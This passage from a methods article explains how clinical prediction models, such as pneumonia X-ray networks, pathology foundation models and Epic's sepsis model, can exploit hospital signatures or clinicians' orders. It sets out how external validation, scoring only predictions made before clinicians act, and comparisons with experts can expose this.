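| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC from hospital alone | AUROC on pooled films | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
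| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on pooled films, but this advantage never carried over to Indiana. The network also scored lower on the Indiana films when the rates were unequal, which suggests that it had partly learned to use the hospital as a shortcut instead of learning about lungs. This second result is much less certain than the first because it rests on 39 cases.

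### Deaths in intensive care

Singh, Mhasawade and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, studied in-hospital deaths among intensive care patients in the United States. They trained a simple regression model at each of the ten hospitals with the most stays in a shared database, then tested it at the other nine. The inputs were the 14 variables of the SAPS-II score: age, whether the patient had come for planned surgery, and 12 physiological measurements from the first 24 hours. They used the same number of stays from every hospital so that sample size couldn't explain differences in the results.

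Models had a median AUROC of 0.801 at a new hospital and typically scored 0.018 lower there than at the hospital where they were trained. A quarter of transfers to a new hospital lowered the score by at least 0.065, and another quarter raised it by at least 0.032. Some of this variation is noise, because the score at the training hospital came from only about 163 stays, which would include 6 to 15 deaths at typical death rates.

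When the researchers pooled hospitals into four regions, the median change shrank to −0.001. The regional models also had about three times as much training data, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from mixing hospitals.

These models had few care-process signals to rely on, since 12 of their 14 inputs were measurements of the body. (Care still had some influence, because the models used each measurement's worst value, and staff who measure more often will find worse values.) Their scores still changed from hospital to hospital, so a drop in AUROC is not enough to show that a model relied on care.

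A different mix of patients can by itself cause a large drop in AUROC. The invented hospital from the section on matching had 1,000 patients with severe lung disease and 1,000 with mild disease, and a model that classified every patient's severity correctly had an AUROC of 0.75. If the model is used in a hospital with 1,800 severe patients and 200 mild ones, with the same risks of death (40% and 5%), it still classifies everyone correctly, but its AUROC falls to 0.57 because most of the patients who survive now have severe disease too.

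One way to check for this is to train a second model at the new hospital. In the invented case, a local model limited to the same two categories would also score 0.57, so the imported model isn't the problem. In the pneumonia study, the Mount Sinai network's score fell by 0.085, from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at the NIH, but a network trained at the NIH scored only 0.750 there. More than half of the drop may therefore be due to harder films or noisier labels. The NIH network scored 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.107 below the local network. Harder films don't explain that gap, since the local network did well on them. But the local network may have been using Mount Sinai's own shortcuts, so the gap may not be entirely due to the NIH network's failure to read lungs.

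The meaning of the outcome can also change between hospitals. *Predicting Sepsis Mortality in a Population-Based National Database* warns that discharge policies may bias studies of death in hospital. If one hospital moves dying patients to a hospice and another keeps them, the first will record a lower death rate even if patients from both die at the same rate. Death within 30 days is a better outcome for comparing hospitals if researchers can trace deaths after discharge.

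### Why a model that relies on care can pass

In the first worked example, the model that detected only whether a film was portable would score 0.77 at any hospital that used portable films for the same kinds of patients at the same rates. Many hospitals use portable films in a similar way, and night-time blood tests tend to mark sick patients in most places. A model could rely on these signals and pass external validation at dozens of hospitals. Zech and colleagues, discussing portable films and pneumonia, write that such models "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility".

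Not all care signals transfer this well; Pike's observation patterns didn't. External validation detects habits that vary between hospitals better than habits that nearly all hospitals share.

Testing in another hospital can also fail to reveal a site marker, even one that affects every prediction. Suppose a network adds the same amount to a patient's score whenever the film looks as if it came from a hospital with many deaths. If all the test films come from one new hospital, they may all get the same addition. The patients' ranking then stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change, but every predicted risk is too high.

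This is a problem of calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual rates. The developer can detect a constant error by comparing the average predicted risk with the share of patients who died. The developer can also check the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predictions have the right spread and below 1 when high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. Singh and colleagues found a median slope of 0.853 at new hospitals. In the pneumonia study, slopes ranged from 0.047 to 10.4, so some networks that still ranked films reasonably well gave almost meaningless probabilities.

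Steady accuracy across hospitals is stronger evidence that a model relies on the patient's condition when its inputs carry little information about care. *International comparisons of laboratory values from the 4CE collaborative* describes a model that predicts death from COVID-19 and stayed accurate across health systems and countries. It used nine common blood tests, which the researchers selected because few patients were missing them, so the decision to order them can't have revealed much.

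### Looking for the hospital in a model's features

Developers increasingly build image models on foundation models, as Guo and colleagues did with health records. The foundation model converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, and the developer trains a small model on those features for each task. If the features reveal which hospital an image came from, any model trained on them can use that information as a shortcut.

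Most of the recent research on this uses microscope slides of tissue. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, which leaves a recognisable signature. *Biased data, biased AI* examined slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on images of everyday objects identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Features from a network trained to classify cancers did so with 86% accuracy, so training on medical images evidently doesn't remove the signature.

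De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models on 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar features. Their robustness index is the total number of these neighbours, across all patches, with the same cancer type, divided by the total number from the same centre. Only one model scored above 1, with 1.2. Using the features of another model, Phikon-v2, they could predict the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

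The researchers also checked whether the centre caused errors. They used a simple classifier that gave each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours, then looked at the neighbours that had led to wrong answers. If the centre had no influence, one in five of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This is stronger evidence than the 99.3% because it shows that the signature affected predictions.

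*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, tested 20 models on data from 34 centres and found the problem in all of them. Models with a lower robustness index also tended to generalise less well. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

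Developers can reduce the signature. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, retrained ten foundation models to be less sensitive to scanners and stains. The models' average index on the newer benchmark rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and their performance on other tasks generally improved. Some of the signature remained, and one model still scored only 0.24 on one of the three datasets. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found that even the best models for classifying soft-tissue tumours lost 6–10% of their accuracy on slides stained at several institutions. Adding a few outside slides to the classifier's training data recovered much of the loss.

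The features of other kinds of images also reflect where the images came from. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) warns that the CT scans with the most similar features may share a scanner or protocol rather than a disease. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, compared which chest films different foundation models treated as similar. The models' agreement depended more on the films' source dataset and view than on the findings in them.

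A mammography study shows why finding a site marker isn't enough. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a Canadian screening programme, where it scored 0.737. Adding abnormal cases from two outside collections lowered the score to between 0.620 and 0.644. The same features could be used to identify an image's source with an AUROC of 0.9998. The researchers suggest that the model had shifted towards detecting the source.

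Another of their results is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They tested the models on sets in which all the normal images were Canadian but many of the abnormal ones came from outside. A model that detected the source should have scored extremely well on these sets, but the scores were only about 0.65. The outside cases clearly didn't help, but the model may have made little use of the source, even though its features contained it.

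The cleanest design keeps the patients the same and changes only the laboratory. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, did this for models that predict survival in colorectal cancer. They had two slides from each of 2,875 patients. A British laboratory prepared and scanned one, and a Norwegian laboratory stained the other and scanned it on five machines. Any difference between predictions for the same patient had to come from the tissue sample or its processing.

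Models built on six of the eight foundation models put both images from the same patient in the same one of two outcome groups for 90–93% of image pairs. The figures for the other two were about 86% and 80%. With the weakest, moving a patient's tissue to another laboratory or scanner would therefore change the predicted group about one time in five.

The researchers then added a penalty during training for giving different predictions when the same tissue was scanned on different scanners. Agreement rose above 95% for the six better foundation models, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. A very large penalty made the predictions even more consistent but less accurate. Consistency alone is a poor target, because a model that gave every patient the same risk would be perfectly consistent.

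### Running the test at a new hospital

The developer should choose test hospitals for their policies as well as their location. A hospital that X-rays nearly every inpatient at the bedside is the most useful site for testing whether a model relies on portable films. For troponin orders, the most useful site is a hospital that tests everyone with chest pain.

It then makes sense to test the care-only model at the new hospital alongside the full one. If the care-only model does as well as before, the move hasn't disrupted the care signals, and a steady score for the full model reveals little. These invented results show how the comparison works:

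| Care-only model, old → new hospital | Full model, old → new hospital | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.88 → 0.87 | The full model may still rely on care |
| 0.80 → 0.58 | 0.88 → 0.87 | The full model can do without these care signals |
| 0.80 → 0.58 | 0.88 → 0.72 | The full model probably relied on care, unless a local physiology model also scores poorly |

The results should have a separate line for each hospital, giving the AUROC and its interval, the number of deaths, and the average predicted risk beside the actual death rate. A pooled AUROC can hide a weak model, as the 0.931 for pneumonia did. Missed deaths are also worth reporting by patient group. Singh and colleagues found that, at a typical new hospital, the share of deaths their models missed differed by about 9 percentage points between two broad racial groups, a difference the AUROC did not show.

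To look for site markers, the developer can train a simple classifier to predict the hospital from the model's features. The test cases should have the same mix of diagnoses and outcomes at each hospital, or the classifier may succeed by detecting sicker patients. If it still succeeds, the developer should then check whether the model's errors vary by hospital, as de Jong and colleagues did.

A hospital also changes over time, so a model that passed once may fail later. Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, retested a finished model on 5,893 more recent patients. Testing a model before and after a known change is more informative, because the two groups of patients are usually more alike than those of two different hospitals.

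Suppose some wards start drawing blood from every patient at 4 am, so the time of the draw no longer helps identify the sicker patients. The model's AUROC on those wards falls from 0.84 to 0.76, while on wards that kept the old routine it falls from 0.84 to 0.83 over the same months. The new routine probably accounts for about 0.07 of the drop, and the remaining 0.01 could be due to the season or a change in patients.

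New equipment calls for a similar check. A laboratory can scan the same slides on the old and new machines and compare the model's predictions. Radiographers can't X-ray patients twice just to test a model, but some patients will have films from both machines within a day or so for medical reasons. These patients are likely to be sicker than average, and their condition may change between films, so this comparison is less exact than one using rescanned slides.

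## Scoring only the predictions made before clinicians act

A sepsis warning that always follows the doctor's order for a blood culture comes too late, even if it is equally accurate in twenty hospitals. To check the timing, the developer finds the first recorded sign that staff suspected the problem, discards every prediction made after it, and scores the rest.

That sign is a recognition proxy, a recorded event such as a blood culture order that stands in for the moment clinicians began to suspect the condition. That moment itself is rarely recorded.

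Suppose a patient's risk score is 4 when she arrives and 5 when a doctor orders a blood culture. It rises to 18 an hour after the order and to 40 once she meets the formal criteria for sepsis. Her highest score is 40 over the whole stay, 18 before she meets the criteria and 5 before the order. A study that uses the 40 or the 18 gives the model credit for a warning the doctor didn't need, because it came after the order.

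### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems makes medical record software that serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to its chief executive, cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the company's sepsis model. The first version calculates a weighted sum of items from the record, including antibiotics, every 20 minutes and reports it as a score from 0 to 100.

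*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this version on 77,582 adult hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. It used orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as proxies for clinicians recognising sepsis. The study follows a suggestion by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, whose charges-only model had raised the same suspicion about hospital predictions in general.

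The researchers gave each stay the model's highest score from before the cut-off, because a hospital's alert goes off the first time a score passes the threshold.

| Predictions counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Before an order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids) | 0.55 |
| Before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 |
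| Before the first diagnostic order (culture or lactate) | 0.49 |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 |

The 0.87 includes scores from after the patient developed sepsis, so it doesn't measure early warning. The 0.62 may not be a fair test either, because in 84.8% of the sepsis cases staff had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria.

At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 79% of sepsis cases over the whole stay, 38% before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and 20% before the first order. Of the stays it flagged before the first order, 5% involved sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all stays, so an alert that early carried almost no information.

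Of the single orders, the blood culture made the most difference as a cut-off. Kamran and colleagues suggest that doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. Fluid orders made almost no difference, but staff placed them in only 29% of sepsis cases, typically a few minutes after the patient had met the criteria, so this cut-off rarely removed any predictions. Diagnostic orders tend to come before treatment orders, so using them as the cut-off makes the model predict earlier, which is harder. The ranking therefore reflects how early and how often staff place each order, as well as how much it reveals.

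### Less data and less time

Predictions made before the first order draw on less data. Among the sepsis cases, the record held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at that point, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. The illness may also have had less time to produce signs. Even a model that never used orders might therefore do badly on these early predictions.

Kamran and colleagues checked this by building a baseline model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before the criteria were met to 0.51 for those made before the first order. The baseline didn't use orders, so most of its 0.09 drop presumably came from predicting earlier with less data. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15, and the extra 0.06 or so might reflect its reliance on orders.

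That subtraction is very rough. The baseline was close to chance, so it couldn't fall much further, and it also contained care signals, because staff take vital signs more often when they are worried. In a second check, the researchers grouped the sepsis cases by the number of orders in the record. The Epic model did worse before treatment in every group, but the gap was smaller in groups with more orders.

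The result supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, before staff acted, this model's highest scores didn't pick out the patients at this hospital who would get sepsis. It doesn't show that 0.15 of the AUROC came from copying doctors, because cutting records short also changes which patients and predictions remain and how common the outcome is among them, as Yang and colleagues explain.

The AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, and its 95% interval (0.46 to 0.48) excludes 0.5. The scoring method probably explains this more than the model does. If scores were random, and one patient had k of them and another had m, the first patient would have the higher maximum with probability k/(k + m). With 10 scores for each patient with sepsis and 20 for each patient without, a model that scored at random would get an AUROC of 0.33.

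Real scores change slowly from one hour to the next, so the effect is weaker, but the Michigan patients still had very unequal chances to reach a high score. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, and most of these had an order before that.

Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in intensive care in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*. They matched each patient without sepsis to a random patient who developed it within the length of the first patient's stay, and stopped counting both patients' scores at the same hour. For a model scored on each patient's highest prediction, this matching raised the AUROC by 0.04 in American data and 0.08 in data from Berlin.

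Matching the end points doesn't always improve a model's measured performance. When Do and colleagues scored one prediction six hours before the end point, matching lowered the AUROC in the American data by 0.14. Without matching, the predictions for patients who didn't have sepsis came shortly before discharge, when those patients were stable and easy to recognise as low risk.

### The second version

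In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which uses boosted decision trees and can be tuned to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. It was between 0.80 and 0.90 when the study also excluded predictions made after the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. Excluding predictions made after any single type of order lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.02 at any site.

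This result is very different from 0.62 and 0.47. The table compares the two studies, with Wong and colleagues' lengths of stay converted from days.

| Version and site | Median stay, patients without sepsis | Median time to sepsis criteria | AUROC before criteria | AUROC before first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Michigan | 86 hours | 5 hours | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 2, Michigan | 17 hours | 8.7 hours | 0.82 | 0.80 |
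| 2, Oregon | 24 hours | 7.2 hours | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 2, Emory | 5 hours | 3.7 hours | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 2, MetroHealth | 5 hours | 4.9 hours | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The new version is almost certainly a better model. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis, and version 2 did better at every site, both on predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria and on those made before the first order. But version 2 still uses care data. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists diagnoses, medication and procedures among the model's inputs, alongside vital signs and laboratory values.

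The test was also easier in Wong and colleagues' study. Version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on their data before patients met the criteria, mostly well above the 0.62 it scored in Kamran and colleagues' earlier study. The earlier study covered only inpatients, whereas the newer one included everyone assessed in the emergency department, many of whom went home within hours. Patients with minor problems, such as a sprained ankle, are easy to tell from patients with sepsis.

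Dutta and colleagues found that version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 across 198,494 encounters in the Boston area, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and these included only 6% of the sepsis cases.

The lengths of stay are consistent with this. In the first study, patients without sepsis had far more time than sepsis patients to produce a high score. In the second, they had somewhat more time at Michigan and Oregon and about the same at Emory and MetroHealth, where version 2 did best. Wong and colleagues suggest that it did best at those two sites because sepsis that begins before admission is easier to predict, and both explanations could be true.

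The studies also defined sepsis differently. Kamran and colleagues counted patients who met either the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the criteria behind SEP-1, a national measure of hospital quality. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a consensus definition common in research. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the same model scored 0.85 on the CDC's definition, 0.89 on Sepsis-3 and 0.94 on SEP-1. The largest difference between these scores, 0.09, is much smaller than the gap between 0.47 and 0.80 at Michigan.

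Both studies used each patient's highest score, so the unit of scoring doesn't explain why their results differ. The unit does affect what 0.80 to 0.90 means for a doctor who gets the alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) scored version 2 in two ways on 31,951 hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.86 with one score per patient, but averaged 0.62 when the latest scores at each hour of the stay were used to predict sepsis in the next eight hours. The second method also gave 24 false alerts for each true one, compared with 6 for the first.

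Tuttle and colleagues attribute the gap partly to hindsight. For patients who developed sepsis, their per-patient method used the highest score from the eight hours before onset, a period clinicians can't identify in advance. For patients without sepsis, it used the highest score from the whole stay.

Wong and colleagues' per-prediction figures were higher, from 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Their hospitals had tuned the model, unlike Tuttle and colleagues'. The hourly method also compares only patients who have been in hospital equally long, so a model's result doesn't improve if it gives higher scores on arrival, when most sepsis occurs. Wong and colleagues applied the order-bounded analysis only to whole encounters, so it doesn't show how well individual alerts work before staff act.

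Another limitation is that Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count. They did this because Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in that hour until a blood count is available, as the scores vary too much. The exclusion removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and these patients were probably among those for whom a quick warning mattered most.

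### Labels built from doctors' decisions

No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers label cases using the medical record. Wong and colleagues applied the Sepsis-3 definition by requiring a culture of some body fluid, at least two doses of antibiotics around the same time, and a 2-point worsening on a scale of organ function. Clinicians decide whether to order the culture and give the antibiotics.

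In *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) use the term "incorporation bias" for cases in which a model's inputs also help define its outcome. The first Epic model is an example when the definition of sepsis includes antibiotics, because antibiotics are then both an input and part of the outcome.

The Berlin data had no culture results, so Do and colleagues counted an infection as suspected when a patient got antibiotics every day for at least three days. Of the 5,351 patients who met this criterion, 4,134 counted as having sepsis. A classifier that used only this criterion to predict sepsis would have an AUROC of 0.98. That information wouldn't be available in advance, but predicting sepsis in these data is largely predicting which patients will get a long course of antibiotics.

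A patient whose sepsis nobody suspects may never get a culture or antibiotics, and then the study doesn't count her as a case. If the model flags her, the study records a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out untreated sepsis. This matters because a warning system is mainly meant to find the patients doctors miss, and a label based on cultures and antibiotics can't be used to measure whether the model finds them.

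The label also determines when the outcome is considered to begin. Dutta and colleagues dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first. When they repeated the analysis with only the predictions from before those orders, the AUROC didn't fall, but it could hardly have done so because the main analysis already stopped at about the same point.

Scoring only the predictions made before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's discussion, which reports that performance before clinical recognition was not significantly worse under any definition of recognition.

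In the lactate result, the area under the precision–recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This score tends to be higher when the outcome is more common, so the rise suggests that sepsis was considerably more common among the patients left in the analysis. Some of the fall in AUROC may therefore come from comparing sicker patients with each other.

A similar overlap may be one reason the cut-off made so little difference in Wong and colleagues' study. At three of the four sites, the model's median warning time was at most an hour shorter when they measured it to the first order rather than the onset of Sepsis-3.

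Doctors may also act well before the onset time recorded in the label. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, showed 153 clinicians descriptions of real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that predicts the onset four hours ahead would make its prediction three hours after the time they chose. The study used only eight cases, and clinicians reading a case description are probably more alert than clinicians on a busy ward.

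Finally, an alert can help create the label used to score it. If a doctor responds to an alert by ordering a culture and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to count as having sepsis. Staff at Wong and colleagues' hospitals could see version 2's alerts. Sepsis rates didn't change when it replaced version 1, which is somewhat reassuring, but version 1 had also been sending alerts. Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the model while it ran in the background, with its scores hidden from staff.

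### Choosing the sign of recognition

Checking that every input was in the record before the model used it rules out leakage, but Yang and colleagues prove that it doesn't establish whether the model or the doctor detected the illness first. In a version of their example with clock times added, a doctor who is always right about sepsis orders a culture at 2 am. The model detects the order and raises an alert at 3 am, and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis at 9 am. Using only valid data, the model has an AUROC of 1.0 and gives six hours' warning, but its alert comes an hour after the doctor ordered the culture.

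The warning time is the model's lead over the doctor (here −1 hour) plus the doctor's lead over the recorded event (7 hours). If the hospital had recorded the sepsis at 11 am, the model would appear to give eight hours' warning without having improved. Studies should therefore report the model's lead over the doctor separately.

Yang and colleagues group the possible proxies into four kinds.

| Proxy | Example | Main weakness | Likely timing |
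|---|---|---|---|
| Written suspicion | "Suspected bile leak" in a ward note | Staff may write it late or not at all | Can be the earliest |
| Investigation | Culture, lactate, scan, specialist opinion | May be routine | Often before treatment |
| Treatment | Antibiotics, transfer to intensive care | The decision has already been made | Usually later |
| Formal documentation | Diagnosis code, complication grade | Staff may add it after the outcome | Can lag by days |

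They recommend choosing the proxy before seeing any results, then repeating the analysis with reasonable alternatives. A model may perform well on predictions made before antibiotics but poorly on those made before cultures. It could still help a doctor decide on treatment while the culture is pending, but it wouldn't help decide whom to test.

Routine orders need a separate rule. If a department runs a lactate test on every new arrival, ending the scoring at that test would discard nearly every prediction. It makes sense to apply the same rule to patients with and without sepsis, since many patients without it also get cultures and antibiotics. The developer also has to decide how to handle patients who have no proxy order, and can reasonably give them matched end points.

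Even with a well-chosen proxy, the data contain some signs of clinicians' suspicion, such as how often a worried nurse checked the patient's blood pressure before a doctor ordered anything. Yang and colleagues would therefore let a developer claim only that the model predicts the outcome before the chosen proxy. A model that fails even this test may still be useful for passing on clinicians' concern, which is roughly what the CONCERN system does with nurses' charting.

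*Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* selects patients instead of cutting records short. It separates sepsis patients by whether staff ordered a blood culture or a set of sepsis screening tests within 30 minutes of triage, and evaluates the model on each group. A warning could make the most difference in the group without early orders.

### Using only what exists at triage

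Prasad and colleagues built a model that can't use doctors' suspicions about the current visit. Its nine inputs, such as age, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen level, are available for almost every patient at triage, before anyone orders a test. It had an AUROC of 0.77 on held-out patients and between 0.74 and 0.79 at four hospitals in a later period. Adding the answers to three yes-or-no questions and whether the patient had a major chronic illness raised the AUROC to 0.83 on held-out patients and 0.78–0.83 at the four hospitals. However, reviewers reading patients' charts, rather than bedside staff, answered the three questions.

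These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.51 for Kamran and colleagues' baseline. Prasad and colleagues deliberately included extra patients with low blood pressure who had received antibiotics, and most emergency department patients are quite different. But they scored every patient once, at the same point in the visit, so no patient had more chances than another to reach a high score. Vital signs can probably predict sepsis better than the 0.51 suggests.

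In the training group of the same data, 51% of patients without sepsis never had a lactate test, compared with 1% of those with sepsis. Predicting sepsis only from whether anyone ordered the test would give an AUROC of 0.75, close to the triage model's 0.78 in that group.

Prasad and colleagues warn that a model that relies on clinicians' actions can lead to what they call an awareness deadlock. If a doctor doesn't suspect sepsis and orders no lactate test, the missing result lowers the model's risk estimate. The low estimate reassures the doctor, who delays the test further, so this patient would be safer without the model. They cite a published model that replaced missing results with −9,999, in effect an impossibly healthy lactate.

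Scoring only predictions made before an order may not expose the deadlock. The patients caught in it may never get an order, and if the label requires one, they count as healthy.

### Claiming to have seen the change first

Developers sometimes make the stronger claim that their model detected a deterioration before the staff did. A good AUROC on predictions made before the first order isn't enough to support this, because a model can predict sepsis from a patient's age and chronic illnesses before any deterioration has begun.

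Yang and colleagues point out that the risk of a future event doesn't determine what is happening now. Suppose a model correctly gives two groups of patients a 30% and a 70% risk of sepsis. If everyone who is deteriorating gets sepsis and nobody else does, 30% of the first group and 70% of the second are deteriorating. If 80% of deteriorating patients and 20% of the others get it, the shares are 17% and 83%. Data on who later had sepsis can't show which of these cases is true.

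They therefore ask for an independent judgement of when the change became recognisable. In their example, reviewers assess patients on the third day after major pancreatic surgery using only the observations, drain fluid and laboratory results available by 6 am. The reviewers don't know what happened next, and the cases include patients who recovered normally. Repeating this for several times of day shows when the reviewers last saw nothing wrong and when they first saw a problem.

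The developer first has to show that these judgements are clinically sound and that reviewers agree reasonably well. Then the model's scores have to match the judgements without too many false alerts per day of monitoring. The timing of the alerts doesn't mean much until both conditions are met.

If the reviewers see nothing wrong at 6 am but see a problem at noon, and a doctor orders a scan at 6 pm, an alert at 5 am is a prediction of future trouble. An alert at 9 am is ambiguous, because the change may or may not have been recognisable by then. An alert at 2 pm supports the claim that the model recognised the change four hours before the order.

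This would be expensive, and Yang and colleagues propose it without trying it on patients. It also still depends partly on care, since the reviewers can assess only the measurements that exist, and staff may have taken some of those because they were worried. The simpler test with a recognition proxy is enough for a developer who claims only to predict a later outcome.

### When the outcome is death

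Predicting death instead of sepsis solves the problem of the label's definition. A death counts whether or not anyone ordered a culture, so flagging a patient whom the doctors missed can count as a correct prediction. The date of death is also more reliable than the date sepsis began.

Choosing a proxy for a doctor's suspicion is harder when the outcome is death, because no single order shows that a doctor thinks the patient may die. An unplanned transfer to intensive care, a call to the emergency team or a decision not to resuscitate could each serve as the proxy, but they may be days apart. If a doctor has been worried since Monday and the transfer happens on Wednesday, the data before a cut-off at the transfer will include two days of care influenced by that worry. Trying several proxies is therefore even more important for death than for sepsis.

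For a model that uses chest films, part of the problem can't be solved, because the model can't make its first prediction until a clinician has acted by ordering a film.

The time windows also remain unequal. If patients who die have only a few hours of predictions before the cut-off and survivors have a week, the survivors' highest scores will be inflated, just as they were for the Michigan patients without sepsis.

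Treatment after the cut-off can also change the outcome the model is trying to predict. Two patients may be equally ill and have the same score, but one is then given antibiotics and lives, while the other waits until the next day for them and dies. No model could have ranked the two correctly from the earlier data, and if it flagged both, the survivor counts as a false alarm. As Yang and colleagues note, estimating what would have happened without the antibiotics requires a different kind of study, designed to measure the effect of treatment.

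## Comparing the model with experts on equal information

A model may predict deaths before staff act and still not have outperformed them. Whether it did also depends on what the experts saw and what the researchers asked them. Such comparisons are common. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a review of 56 cancer studies, found that researchers in 40 of them judged a model's usefulness by comparing it with clinicians.

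Suppose a radiologist reports "no pneumonia, heart slightly enlarged", and the patient dies of a stroke eight months later. A model trained to predict death had assigned a high risk based on the same film. If researchers turn the report into a risk score and compare AUROCs, this case counts in the model's favor, although the radiologist read the film correctly and never made a prediction about death.

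### Who the expert is

The word "expert" can refer to people with very different information.

| Expert | Information | What it suggests if the model does better |
|---|---|---|
| Reader with the image only | The film | The model gets more information about the outcome from a film |
| Reader with the chart | The film, history and test results | The model predicts better than a specialist who has the record but hasn't met the patient |
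| Treating clinician | All of this, the patient's appearance and the plan for treatment | The model may have information that the staff lack or don't use |

Most imaging studies seem to compare models with professionals who see only the images. The review *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019) includes 14 studies that tested both on the same images. The models detected disease in 87% of cases and the professionals in 86%, with specificities of 93% and 91%. But only four studies gave the professionals additional clinical information, according to the University of Birmingham (2019).

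Withholding the patient's history puts radiologists at a disadvantage. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that varied the information radiologists received. According to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), 227 radiologists judged 324 chest films, with or without the patient's history and with or without a model's prediction. The history improved their performance, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Because the history helps, a model that beats radiologists who have only the film might not beat them in their normal work.

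The treating clinician is the most relevant comparison for a hospital but also the hardest to use. If the model has the chart, its inputs partly reflect what that clinician already suspected. The clinician's treatment can also prevent the predicted outcome, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm.

The comparison also depends on whether the model and the experts each give a graded score or a yes-or-no answer. *Neurologists-level interpretable CT-based deep neural network for prediction of hemorrhagic transformation* compared a network with specialists at predicting bleeding after a stroke. The network had an AUROC of 0.84, and the specialists averaged 0.68. The specialists' AUROCs are close to what yes-or-no answers would give, while the network could rank every patient. At its reported threshold, the network had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 80%. If it had given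 only yes-or-no answers at that threshold, its AUROC would have been 0.76, so about half of its lead comes from its finer scale.

### A mortality model built on screening films

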